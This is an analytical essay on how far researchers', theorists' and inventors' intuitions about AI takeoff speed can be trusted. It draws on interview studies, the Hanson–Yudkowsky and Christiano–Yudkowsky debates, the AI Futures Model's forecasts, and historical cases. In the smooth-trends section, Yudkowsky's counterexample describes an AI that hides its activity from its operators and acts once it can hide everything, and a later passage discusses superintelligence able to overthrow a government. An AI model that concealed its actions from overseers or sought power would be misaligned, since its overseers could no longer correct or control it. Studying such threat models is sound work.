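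*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews, which gave researchers more room to explain their views. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at a leading AI company (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI), four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The others came from elsewhere in industry and from nonprofits.

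Twenty of the 25 interviewees named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 doubted that growth would be explosive, citing technical constraints such as a shortage of computing power (raised in 11 interviews) or data (raised in five). At least 11 people must therefore have considered automated AI research a severe risk while doubting that it would lead to an explosion.

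Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI could easily produce plenty of both.

Researchers at companies mostly thought that steady improvements would be enough to automate AI research. Academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would require new ideas, and were also more sceptical about explosive growth. Former company researchers had mixed views. There were exceptions, such as a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work, which the professor pictured as an enormous search through possible ways of training a model. But a PhD student thought language models couldn't produce ideas that change a field, partly because nobody can recognise such ideas in advance.

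This split is mainly about the arrival of such AI rather than the speed of takeoff. One company researcher, for example, criticised the idea that self-improvement would suddenly start one day and expected a much more gradual change. The definition given to participants was also a low bar, covering any AI system able to "meaningfully contribute" to developing leading models. AI passed that bar in 2026, so the company researchers were right about the path to AI of this kind. That doesn't show whether they were right about explosive growth.

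The numbers aren't reliable estimates for the profession. Only 14 percent of those invited took part, and ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or contacts made in a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People worried about AI may therefore be overrepresented. Field and colleagues also sought out contrarian views, which helps show the range of opinion but not how common each view is.

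The way they classified the interviews may also have exaggerated the split. They used Anthropic's model Claude to sort participants into categories, and their example prompt included the type of organisation each person worked for. This might have made Claude more likely to classify company researchers as seeing a clear path when their answers were ambiguous. Leaving affiliations out of the prompt would have avoided the problem.

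The much larger survey of AI authors found little difference between academia and industry when it asked about the chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe from AI. The median answer in both groups was 5 percent. This doesn't refute the split, because the question was about danger and most people in industry work outside the five leading companies. But if the split is real, it probably has more to do with those companies than with working in industry generally.

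### Why company and academic researchers might differ

Participants offered several explanations, and the first was direct experience of progress. A former company researcher attributed much of the difference to "first-person experience of how fast things have gone". People inside the companies remember what models could do two and four years earlier, and sceptical arguments from those years that turned out to be false.

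A claim that models will never do something is a prediction, so researchers who have watched many such predictions fail have received real feedback and have good reason to distrust the next one. Academics have also learned from experience, and participants traced their scepticism partly to decades in which AI failed to deliver what its promoters had promised. Each group has learned from the other side's mistakes, but neither has seen what happens once AI does the research.

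Many researchers across the field, not only company staff, have felt progress speed up. In the 2023 survey, 60 percent of respondents said that progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, while 17 percent said it had been faster in the first half. In 2016 the figures were 67 and 10 percent. Even so, the median researcher gave the explosion argument only about even odds.

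Selection could produce the same split without anyone learning anything. Participants at the companies said that "deep believers" often left academia to join them. Someone who expects AI to transform research soon has more reason to move to a company than someone who considers this hype. Sceptics may also be more likely to leave the companies. Agreement inside a company would then partly reflect who joins and who stays, though the only evidence for this in the interviews is what participants had noticed about their colleagues.

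Commercial incentives could also matter. More sceptical participants pointed out that the companies depend on investors and gain from exaggerating what their systems can do. A startup founder said the companies need to raise another $20 billion every year. Because the interviews were anonymous, participants had little reason to advertise, so deliberate exaggeration probably explains little of the split. But incentives can also influence what people sincerely believe, for instance by making them slower to look for flaws in an argument their employer's value depends on.

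Academics face pressure in the other direction. One PhD student said that raising the idea of an intelligence explosion risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described a culture in which "if you're not criticizing, it means that you don't know enough". A company researcher said that academics feared losing funding if they discussed the subject, whereas company leaders encouraged discussing it. These pressures may keep academics from voicing their beliefs, or from thinking about the question at all. Industry researchers were underrepresented in the anonymous survey, yet the median respondent didn't treat the explosion argument as a crackpot idea, which suggests that some public scepticism is reluctance to speak openly.

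The survey also hints that communities shape beliefs. In 2023, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest. Researchers everywhere can read the same papers, so differences in published evidence are unlikely to explain the gap. Interview participants also said that colleagues with similar affiliations tended to think alike, so a hundred researchers at one company provide far fewer than a hundred independent opinions.

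### How to tell the explanations apart

The interviews can't show which explanation is right, because they recorded each person's views only once. Following researchers as they join and leave companies would be more informative, since the explanations predict different changes in their views. The table shows what each explanation predicts if it is the only cause.

| Explanation | On joining a company | After two years there | After leaving and selling any shares |
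|---|---|---|---|
| Experience of progress | Similar to academics | More convinced that the path is clear | Still convinced |
| Selection | Already convinced | Little change | Little change |
| Commercial incentives | Similar to academics | More convinced | Less convinced again |
| Academic penalties | Convinced in private, cautious in public | Convinced in public too | Cautious in public again if they return to academia |

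The mixed views of the four former company researchers don't settle the matter. They might have lost a financial reason to believe, or they might have left because they were already doubtful.

People could also become more convinced after joining because they listen to colleagues, not because they see progress firsthand. Comparing staff within the same company could help separate the two. Legal and finance staff hear the same lunch conversations as the engineers and may own the same kind of shares, but they don't train models. If they become as convinced as the engineers, working with the models isn't what changed the engineers' minds. If only the engineers become more convinced, they have probably learned something from the work, and scoring both groups' forecasts would show whether it made them more accurate.

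## Theorists: arguments, analogies and models in place of practice

Some of the people with the strongest views on takeoff have never trained a large model. If these theorists have skilled intuitions about takeoff, they must have learned them outside a laboratory.

Theorists do get quick feedback on their reasoning. Critics often point out a flaw in a published argument within days, and a theorist who gets this kind of criticism for twenty years probably becomes good at spotting flaws. Mathematicians learn in a similar way, and they are on Shanteau's list of experts who perform well. But critics can only say whether a conclusion follows from its premises, not whether a takeoff forecast came true. So we should expect theorists to be good at judging inferences, but we have no similar reason to expect them to be good at choosing premises or sensing which historical case AI resembles.

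### Hanson and Yudkowsky on method

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky spent several weeks arguing on a blog about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that one small project would overtake the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) later collected the posts.

Hanson began with a case unrelated to AI, an imaginary company called UberTool. The company picks a set of tools that help improve one another and keeps the improvements to itself. It plans to continue until its costs are low enough to let it enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people improve other tools, but by Hanson's count this mutual improvement had substantially changed the growth of the world economy at most three times in history.

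Douglas Engelbart came closer than anyone else Hanson knew of to trying this in real life. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing and hypertext. If self-improvement could carry a small group past everyone else, this looked like an ideal opportunity. But Engelbart lost most of the funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that the small ones come from a big community of builders and users. Hanson argued that anyone who found UberTool implausible needed a reason to find a self-improving AI more plausible.

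Yudkowsky's reason was "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its further work or changes its own structure. He argued that a better mouse didn't change the brains of Engelbart's researchers, whereas an AI that improved its own code would immediately be better at improving code. Hanson wasn't sure what recursivity meant and didn't see why AIs would have more of a cumulative advantage than people with tools. By then the two had largely agreed on a list of about fifteen factors that determine how far a winner pulls ahead, such as how easily competitors can copy one another. They still disagreed about how those factors would combine for AI.

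Hanson held that everyone reasons with abstractions, which keep some features of a thing and ignore the rest. Working out how hard a hammer hits, for example, requires the length of the handle and the weight of the head but not the colour. Most possible abstractions are useless, so Hanson wanted people to try them on familiar cases, where others can see whether they work, before applying them to something as remote as superintelligence. Economists had long tested their ideas about growth in this way, but nobody had done so for Yudkowsky's ideas about recursion.

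Hanson himself forecast fast growth. The world economy took roughly 250,000 years to double when people lived by hunting, about 1,000 years under farming and about 15 years under industry. Farming shortened the doubling time about 250-fold and industry about 67-fold, so another change on that scale would shorten it to between three weeks and three months. But Hanson expected the whole economy to speed up together. Farming and industry had not left one group in control of everything, mainly, Hanson thought, because information leaked to competitors.

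Yudkowsky agreed that past cases are the best guide when the same causes are at work. For example, people predict how long a project will take more accurately by looking up similar projects than by imagining the steps. When the causes change, forecasters end up arguing about which cases count as similar. He then recommended a "weak inside view", which means picturing the causal process and drawing only loose conclusions, on points where the considerations fall heavily on one side.

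A later example of Yudkowsky's, about Moore's law, shows the problem with relying on familiar cases. Suppose that chips have become twice as good every 18 months, and that the next chip designers are programs that think a million times as fast as people. One could expect the next doubling after another 18 months on the calendar, or after 18 months of the designers' thinking, which would take about 47 seconds. Every past designer thought at human speed, so both rules fit the past data equally well, and testing them on familiar cases can't show which is right.

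This is a good reply to Hanson, but it also removes the only check on Yudkowsky's alternative. If no past case can show how much recursivity matters, people have to go by how convincing the causal story feels, and stories can feel convincing to people with no skill. Hanson's rule has a similar gap. Economists tested their abstractions on economies in which people did the research, and someone still has to judge whether an economy run by AI is similar enough.

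### Smooth trends and thresholds

Yudkowsky had a similar dispute with Christiano in September 2021, after reading Christiano's 2018 essay on takeoff speeds and writing down objections along the way. The essay's central argument runs roughly as follows:

1. It is usually easier to build a slightly worse version of something than the thing itself.
2. If many people are trying to build it, someone will therefore build the slightly worse version first.
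3. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would change the world almost as much.
4. So the world will change enormously before incredibly intelligent AI exists.

Yudkowsky mainly attacked the third step. Inventions have precursors, but a precursor can contain 95 percent of the technology and have almost none of the effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first aeroplane, but these weren't machines that flew 80 percent slower. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, added little to existing methods but still broke the trend in how well programs played Go. Chimpanzees, by Yudkowsky's estimate, have at least 95 percent of what makes a human brain work but nowhere near 10 percent of humanity's effect on the world.

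Gradual improvement can also change behaviour suddenly. An AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait, because they would catch it, but once it can hide everything, it has a reason to act. Yudkowsky stressed that such stories were counterexamples rather than predictions, meant to show that the first two steps could be true and the conclusion false. The logic works, and anyone can check it. But it doesn't show how often precursors are weak, which one would need to know to estimate the probability of an abrupt takeoff.

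Christiano's essay had already discussed chimpanzees, arguing that evolution selected for reproduction and not for the ability to build power stations, so that ability could leap when it appeared. Companies try to make AI useful, so its usefulness should rise more smoothly. Alexander compared the human leap to the overnight jump in sales at a firm that forgot to have a sales department and then opened one. Sales jump only because the firm had neglected something obvious.

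Yudkowsky thought this explained why AI might develop differently from human intelligence without showing that it would. Evolution had at least demonstrated that a small change in design can bring ability in many fields at once. Christiano was assuming that developers would spend years finding partial versions of that ability, each valuable enough to transform the economy, before anyone found the whole thing, but nobody had measured progress of that kind.

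Christiano and Yudkowsky had each found a real weakness in the other's case, but neither weakness was decisive. They still differed in their default expectations. Christiano expects a large effect to have a fairly large precursor unless there is a special reason for a jump, while Yudkowsky sees human evolution as such a reason.

A bet would have given them feedback, but they struggled to find a question they would bet differently on. One obstacle was that Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on its usual path until very late, because regulators and slow institutions would hold AI back. For example, scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly speed up vaccination. Once this period ended, on Yudkowsky's main view, everyone might die within seconds, so nobody could collect on a bet.

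Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. This is precise enough to bet on. But if output grows at 3 percent for another decade, Yudkowsky can say that growth looks like this before an abrupt takeoff, and Christiano can say that takeoff has not begun. Growth figures will therefore distinguish the two views only when it is almost too late to learn from the result.

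### Disputes over reference classes

Participants in the discussion tried to settle it by counting how often technology has jumped. Researchers at AI Impacts had examined 38 historical trends and found ten events that produced large, robust discontinuities. They had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so their figures overstate how common jumps are. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, estimated the true rate at 24 percent. The AI researcher Rohin Shah argued for a much lower starting estimate for AI, perhaps 5 percent. They knew the same history, but their estimates differed by a factor of nearly five before they had considered how AI works.

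The jumps also differ in kind. The Paris Gun, a German cannon of the First World War, fired shells six times as high as any earlier man-made object had gone, but had little military value. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic suddenly made the crossing much faster, because aeroplanes had long been faster than ships but could not fly that far. The gun may be the better comparison if AI leaps ahead on a single test, and the flight may be better if AI crosses a threshold beyond which it can do almost any intellectual work.

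Others doubted that counting was useful at all. Rob Bensinger argued that someone who wanted to predict the power of the first atomic bomb should have studied nuclear physics, not the impact of the first steam engine or telescope. Shah replied that the bomb relied on entirely new physics, which was a reason to expect a jump, and that he saw no equivalent in AI. Both would give up base rates for a good enough theory of the new case, but they disagree about whether anyone has such a theory of intelligence.

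One reader suggested asking which constraint the members of a reference class share. Christiano's examples mostly come from competitive markets, where companies rarely overlook an obvious profit for long. If competition constrains AI developers as tightly, progress should be fairly smooth, but if they regularly overlook large gains, one of them could stumble on something that puts it far ahead. This is an improvement on judging resemblance, which has no clear measure, because people can study how often AI companies miss opportunities.

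But it doesn't remove intuition. The reader guessed that Christiano's sense of how tight the constraint is came from cases such as financial markets. Yudkowsky's seems to come from institutional failures such as the response to Covid-19 and years of poor policy at Japan's central bank. Both sets of cases are real, and a person could become a good judge of either. The third premise of the argument against takeoff intuitions is that such skill doesn't carry over to AI companies, but nobody has tested this.

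### The Olympiad and what it settled

Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one question on which they gave different odds. It was whether, by the end of 2025, AI would be capable of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual six-problem contest for the best secondary-school students. In late 2021, Yudkowsky put the chance at 16 percent or more, and Christiano put it at about 8 percent. In July 2025, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, which was enough for gold.

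Yudkowsky came out ahead (as he would have against most superforecasters, who also thought gold unlikely), but the result says little about which view of takeoff is right. Suppose someone began by considering the two views equally likely, and that each view really implied its holder's odds. After the gold medals, the ratio between them is

0.16 ÷ 0.08 = 2

so Yudkowsky's view now has a probability of two thirds. If AI had failed, the ratio would have been 0.84 ÷ 0.92, or 0.91, and Yudkowsky's view would have fallen only to 48 percent. It would take five independent results like the first, all in the same direction, to make someone more than 95 percent confident.

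The question also mainly concerned when AI would reach a certain level in mathematics, not how fast AI would improve once it did the research. Christiano acknowledged a connection in early 2022, writing that a gold medal might raise the chance of an abrupt takeoff from 30 to 50 percent. This was close to what the stated odds required, since doubling the odds on a 30 percent chance gives 46 percent. But even that update depends on treating a surprise about mathematics as evidence about self-improvement. One detail favored Christiano, who had given AI only a 4 percent chance of solving the hardest problem. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which is usually the hardest.

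Yudkowsky had by then admitted a larger surprise, writing in the September 2021 discussion that during the 2010s deep learning had "scaled and generalized much faster and earlier" than the picture he had defended against Hanson. He concluded that reality can be more extreme than a cautious theory. But a theorist whose picture of how AI would become capable was wrong has less reason to trust the same picture of what comes next, even if the error was to underestimate the speed of progress.

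Events since then have fit Christiano's expectations better, because AI became useful for AI research in stages. Yudkowsky can reply that the threshold is still ahead.

Christiano's forecasts have since become far more alarming. Patel (2026) reports in *Paul Christiano* that Christiano now sees a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows development, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. A four-year doubling of world output requires growth of about 19 percent a year. The world economy has not been growing nearly that fast, so such a doubling could not finish before then. If output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would not count as slow by Christiano's definition.

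Daniel Kokotajlo, another theorist, had pointed to this tension in 2021. If human-level AI were less than ten years away, a gradual takeoff would require the economy to start accelerating soon, and it showed no sign of doing so. Kokotajlo mostly concluded that takeoff would be abrupt, while Christiano mostly concluded that human-level AI was further off. Both positions were consistent, and each man gave up the belief that had seemed less certain to him at the start. Christiano had also led alignment research at OpenAI, so the disagreement wasn't simply between someone with practical experience and someone who had only read about the subject.

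### Intuition inside explicit models

Kokotajlo complained at the time that the debate, including his own writing, contained too much reference class tennis and too little detailed modelling. He later worked with Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to build a detailed model, the *AI Futures Model* (2025). It simulates three stages: AI first automates coding, then becomes as good as the best people at choosing and interpreting experiments (research taste), and finally improves itself without human researchers.

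In the growth model behind the returns parameter, better software speeds up research by allowing a company to run more AI researchers. In the AI Futures Model, it does so mainly by improving their taste. Let *S* be software efficiency, and let *m* be the number of times research taste doubles when *S* doubles. If the supply of computing power stays fixed and coding no longer holds anything up, then

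growth rate of *S* is proportional to *S*^(*m* − β)

where β again describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *m* is larger than β, better taste alone makes each improvement come faster than the last. With the values Lifland chose, this happened in 38 percent of simulations.

The AI Futures Project says that only some of the inputs rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". The effect of those guesses became clear in April 2026. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo gave a median of mid-2028 and Lifland a median of mid-2030 for when a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. When a reader asked why they differed, Lifland replied on the project's blog with the inputs that mattered most.

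| Input | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Effect of moving Kokotajlo's value to Lifland's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current doubling time of time horizons | 4 months | 4.5 months | Coding automated in October 2028 instead of June |
| Time horizon needed to automate coding, at 80 percent success | 1 year | 125 years | Coding automated in December 2029 instead of October 2028 |
| How quickly AI improves at research taste | 3.0 | 2.1 | Superintelligence 1.75 years after coding is automated instead of 1 year |

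They nearly agreed on the first input, for which there are measurements. They differed by a factor of 125 on the second, because nobody has seen how long a task an AI must be able to handle before it can replace a whole programming staff. The third input is by far the most important for takeoff speed. Lifland supported his figure of 2.1 with a long write-up, and Kokotajlo explained his higher figure in a short note, but neither could observe how an AI's taste improves once it is better than every person's.

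Lifland added that these inputs didn't explain everything, and that the largest remaining disagreement outside the model about when AI would automate coding was probably a "pure vibes-level difference". Kokotajlo felt that extrapolating the progress of coding agents led to full automation in 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

The modellers also adjust their results. In December 2025, Lifland's version gave a 43 percent chance that superintelligence would follow within three years of automated coding. Lifland raised this to 60 percent, mainly because the model left out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy, and because researchers might switch to work that needs less computing power. These reasons are sensible, but Lifland set the size of the adjustment by judgement.

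Kokotajlo had a strong feeling that automated coding could not be more than five years away, which conflicted with the model. He mostly went with the model but gave the feeling some weight, because such intuitions had served him well over the past decade. In 2021 he had written a "basically entirely intuition-based" description of AI progress up to 2026, and it had held up well. This may well be skilled intuition of the kind that people can learn by following AI trends. But he was predicting progress directed by people, so his record doesn't show skill at predicting what happens once AI does the research.

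A modeler's inputs can also reflect other people's intuitions. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project calculated from Anthropic's staff surveys that the gain in coding speed from AI was doubling about every 3.5 months, after correcting for one unusually strong model. Kokotajlo used 5 months instead, partly because he deferred to colleagues whose "subjective sense" was that the doubling time was longer. Someone who saw only the 5-month figure could easily mistake it for a measurement.

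The same month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that using time horizons to predict when AI would automate coding had "huge weaknesses". People disagreed strongly about whether the trend should bend upwards as AI improved, and different answers led to vastly different predictions. The three therefore added methods based on coding speed and company revenue.

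Unlike a general sense that things will go fast, a numerical model can turn out to be clearly wrong, as this one did in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had put the chance of such a large speed-up by then at less than 4 percent. All the authors now thought that an AI able to replace every human researcher would probably arrive in 2027.

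The modellers reached the new dates partly by discarding the simulations that had not produced a speed-up of 1.7 by November. In the remaining simulations, the median date for replacing human researchers was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because progress between the two months then looked slower. They learned from feedback within months that some of their assumptions were wrong, but when they tried to find out which ones, they reached no firm conclusion. These assumptions were about the present stage of AI research, which has the most data, so the inputs for later stages deserve less trust.

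Other people who saw the same evidence changed their views less. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the chance of such an AI in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Mowshowitz also suspected that many forecasters had not listened to what the companies had been saying for months and were only now correcting for it.

Ege Erdil, whose work on computer chess produced the lowest estimate of the returns parameter, remained more sceptical. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that makes AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. This question separates the two theorists better than the Olympiad did because it is about an explosion itself. Such an explosion before 2029 would favour Kokotajlo by a factor of at least 2.5, and its absence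 would favour Erdil by a factor of at least 1.6.

### Whether an argument needs an expert

Theorists have a good defence against the charge that their intuitions are untrained. If their conclusions rest entirely on the reasons they give, readers can judge those reasons without trusting the theorist's skill. Readers can check for themselves that the third step of Christiano's argument doesn't follow, or that Moore's law fits two rules that give different answers for faster minds. The AI Futures Project has put its model on a website where visitors can enter their own inputs.

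Checking the steps of an argument is often easier than choosing where to start. Hanson and Yudkowsky examined each other's arguments for weeks in 2008 and debated again in person in 2011, and neither gave up his central claim. Both could follow the reasoning, but they disagreed about whether an AI project is enough like Engelbart's laboratory for the analogy to hold, and no rule of inference settles that. If a theorist picks an analogy because it feels apt, reasoning impeccably from it doesn't make the conclusion more reliable than that feeling.

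A reader of the AI Futures Project blog made a related objection in 2026, writing that if Lifland and Kokotajlo can't persuade each other, studying their work is unlikely to change an outsider's mind much either. Another reader answered that disagreement about speed between people with similar information is interesting in itself.

The objection goes too far, because the two theorists agree about a good deal that an outsider might not know, such as the structure of the problem and which input affects takeoff speed most. But the objection holds for the value of that input. They share a model and most of their evidence yet still give different values, which suggests that at least one of them has no trained sense of the right one.

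Outsiders do have to rely on theorists in one respect, because a person can check every step of an argument and still miss an objection that it leaves out. Someone who has followed the debate since 2008 has probably heard most of the objections and can say which ones have replies. Others can test this knowledge by asking a theorist to present the opposing case and asking an opponent whether the presentation is fair. Experience of the debate is therefore useful for identifying missing objections, even though no takeoff has occurred.

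The third premise is therefore too strong if it means that nothing theorists have learned applies to takeoff. Practice at finding gaps in arguments carries over, because the validity of an inference doesn't depend on its subject. The premise is much more plausible when applied to theorists' sense of which assumptions are true. Yudkowsky did not foresee how early deep learning would succeed, and the AI Futures Project's model gave very low odds to a speed-up that its authors accepted three months later. When a theorist says that takeoff will be abrupt if research taste improves quickly enough, others should examine separately whether taste will improve that quickly and whether abrupt takeoff would follow if it did. They will usually find much better support for the second claim.

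## Inventors and the founders of deep learning

Unlike most theorists, inventors find out whether their starting assumptions were right, because their inventions either work or don't. A few have also seen an idea that most informed people doubted become a widely used technology. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, worked on neural networks for years while most of their field preferred other methods. That experience should have taught them to sense when an unlikely technology is about to succeed, if experience can teach this at all.

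They have also lived through abrupt change. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that nearly every mobile speech recognition system was using a neural network within 18 months of the first papers showing that deep learning helped. In 2013, a type of network developed by LeCun spread through image recognition within months.

An intelligence explosion would be a long series of inventions, most of them made by AI, so inventors' intuitions about inventions might apply to it. The third premise of the argument against takeoff intuitions would then be false for inventors. Some inventors of older technologies also made forecasts, which allow a first check of this idea.

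### Wilbur Wright's forecasts

In 1901, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers flew two years later. Wilbur told this story in a speech in Paris in November 1908, which *Great Aviation Quotes* excerpts, and said the shock had kept him from making any predictions since. The figure may have changed in the retelling. O'Malley, in *It was encouraging to learn*, quotes a biography of the brothers in which Wilbur said "a thousand years".

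Hardly anyone alive knew more about the problem of flight than Wilbur Wright. According to the biography, he made the remark on the way home from a season of glider tests, in which the brothers had learned that they couldn't rely on their predecessors' work. Wilbur took this as bad news in 1901, but Orville later called it encouraging, because it meant that people lacked knowledge, not that flight was impossible. The same discovery could support a long forecast or a short one.

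Wright hadn't really given up predicting, either. *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, his letter of 1 January 1908, repeats an earlier prediction that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. Wright was pleased with how this forecast was holding up, because two years earlier rivals in France had predicted that they would surpass the brothers within three months. Twelve days later, the French aviator Henri Farman won a prize for flying a circle of more than a kilometre, according to Business Jet Traveler's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*.

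Wright had probably underestimated progress again, this time by other people, although he could have called the problem unsolved because Farman's circle was still far short of what the Wrights had done. His rivals had greatly overestimated how much progress they would make.

None of these forecasts concerned how fast aeroplanes would improve once they existed. According to American Heritage, the best flight of December 1903 lasted 59 seconds, and by October 1905 the brothers' third machine could stay up for half an hour. That is about 30 times as long, or a doubling roughly every four and a half months. The brothers then stopped flying until 1908, still unknown to the press and public. Someone who had predicted the exact date of the first flight could easily have missed both the rapid progress and the pause.

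### Rutherford, Szilard and Fermi

The physicist Ernest Rutherford showed in 1911 that atoms have a tiny nucleus, and in 1933 he dismissed the idea of getting useful power from it as "moonshine". According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he was speaking only of the methods and knowledge of his time. Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr agreed with him. People usually leave out his qualification, and often tell the story as an example of a great scientist's blindness.

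They had a good reason. Physicists at the time were firing charged particles at nuclei, and Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* explains that even fast particles hit a nucleus directly only about once in a million tries. That was too rare to run a power station, and no power station has ever worked this way.

On 12 September 1933, Leo Szilard, a less prominent physicist, read a newspaper report of Rutherford's talk and thought of another method, the neutron chain reaction that the Chicago pile achieved nine years later. Rutherford had judged the known method correctly but could not judge one that nobody had thought of. People who forecast that AI progress will stall on today's methods run the same risk, but that is not evidence that a better method exists.

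Szilard was right about the principle but not about the material. A colleague recalls in an interview for Web of Stories that Szilard first expected beryllium to supply the neutrons, and that his experiments with it failed. He needed uranium fission, which other scientists discovered more than five years after he had the idea. Success stories tend to omit such failures, and in the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* version, Szilard's concept worked the first time anyone tried it.

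After the discovery of fission, Szilard wanted physicists to keep their work secret. Enrico Fermi, then one of the leading experts on neutrons, replied "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Fermi what he meant. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 percent, and Rabi objected that 10 percent was not remote. Szilard later recalled that he and Fermi had both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that one would happen.

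Fermi went on to lead the construction of the Chicago pile. His estimate of 10 percent wasn't clearly a mistake, since about one in ten possibilities given that probability should come true, and we can't judge how good his probabilities were from a single case. He changed his mind because he and others measured how many neutrons a splitting nucleus releases.

### Why the stories support both sides

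People who expect an abrupt AI takeoff and people who expect a gradual one can both cite roughly true stories about inventors. The first group can point to Rutherford, who called atomic power "moonshine", and Wright, who thought flight was 50 years away, as proof that even the leading people in a field underestimate what is coming. The second can point to Szilard, who hoped beryllium would sustain a chain reaction, and to the French aviators who gave themselves three months.

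Even a single anecdote can be used to argue for or against trusting inventors' intuitions. The *New York Times* wrote in 1903 that a working flying machine might take between one million and ten million years. Compared with that, Wright's estimate of 50 years seems to show the value of inside knowledge, but it was still far from the two years it actually took.

The stories are also a biased sample. Writers collect confident denials that turned out to be wrong, because they are funny. Such a list would leave out a physicist who rightly dismissed a scheme and an inventor who was sure of success but failed. To learn how often inventors judge correctly, someone has to choose cases without looking at how they ended.

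### Independent inventors and their evaluators

The economist Thomas Åstebro did roughly this with people who invent things on their own rather than for an employer. In *The Return to Independent Invention* (2003), he followed 1,091 inventions and found that 60 percent of those that reached the market lost money. The third row of the table is calculated from that finding.

| Outcome | Inventions | Share of all inventions |
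|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 1,091 | 100% |
| Reached the market | 75 | 7% |
| Reached the market without losing money | about 30 | 3% |
| Returned more than 1,400 percent | 6 | 0.5% |

An investor who had backed all of these inventions would have earned a respectable 11.4 percent a year, but that return came from a handful of huge successes, and the typical inventor lost money. Someone who interviewed only the six most successful inventors would meet people who had rightly believed in their ideas, and might conclude that inventors can tell whether their inventions will succeed.

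People remember the founders of deep learning in large part for persisting in the face of doubt, but inventors with bad ideas often believe in them and persist too. Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007), in *Inventor perseverance after being told to quit*, found that 29 percent of inventors kept spending money on a project after an expert evaluation advised them to stop. The Long and Short's *Ideas Aren't Everything*, which summarises the study's survey of 780 Canadian inventors, reports that they were more optimistic and more overconfident than other people, and that money already spent made it harder for them to give up.

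The advice came from evaluators at the Canadian Innovation Centre, who rated each idea on 37 cues, such as technical feasibility and likely demand. Åstebro and the psychologist Derek Koehler later compared 559 of the evaluators' forecasts with what happened. The evaluators were good at ranking ideas by how likely they were to reach the market. Their probabilities were systematically off because they focused on what distinguished one idea from another and neglected how rarely any idea succeeds. Ranking is a fairer test of their skill than the share of forecasts they got right, because so few ideas succeed that someone who rejected every one would be right more than nine times in ten without giving inventors any useful advice.

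So the cues exist, and Åstebro's 2003 study is further evidence of this, since returns were significantly higher for some kinds of invention that one could identify in advance. Evaluators can learn the cues much more easily than inventors can. An inventor may work for years on one idea and get one result at the end, with no way of knowing whether the idea, the execution or the market was responsible. An evaluator sees hundreds of ideas, rates them all on the same scale and has no savings invested in them. Inventors who continue after being advised to stop also help evaluators learn, because their results show whether the advice was right. Managers never get this information about the candidates they turn down. But evaluators learn only if someone later records the outcomes.

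The evaluators' mixed record suggests a possible limit to an AI pioneer's skill. Ranking ideas resembles research taste, and a pioneer who has it may reliably pick the better of two methods. But the speed of takeoff depends more on how often ideas succeed at all and how much each success adds, which the evaluators misjudged.

### What the founders expect

Hinton has changed his mind more than the other founders. The Chinese profile *他从一个技术推动者转变为人类未来的警示者* (立平坐看云起, 2026) reports that Hinton long expected AI to take 30 to 50 years to surpass people. He abandoned this view in early 2023, when models such as GPT-4 could explain jokes and reason in several steps, and left Google that year to speak freely about the risks.

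In September 2026, Chan and 21 colleagues, including Hinton, Bengio and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning, published a paper on whether automated AI research could trigger an intelligence explosion. They conclude that it could, but Olson (2026) stresses in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* that they consider it far from certain. 董 reports in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* that Hinton wrote a few days later that the idea of an explosion was old, but many leading researchers had only recently come to believe one might happen soon.

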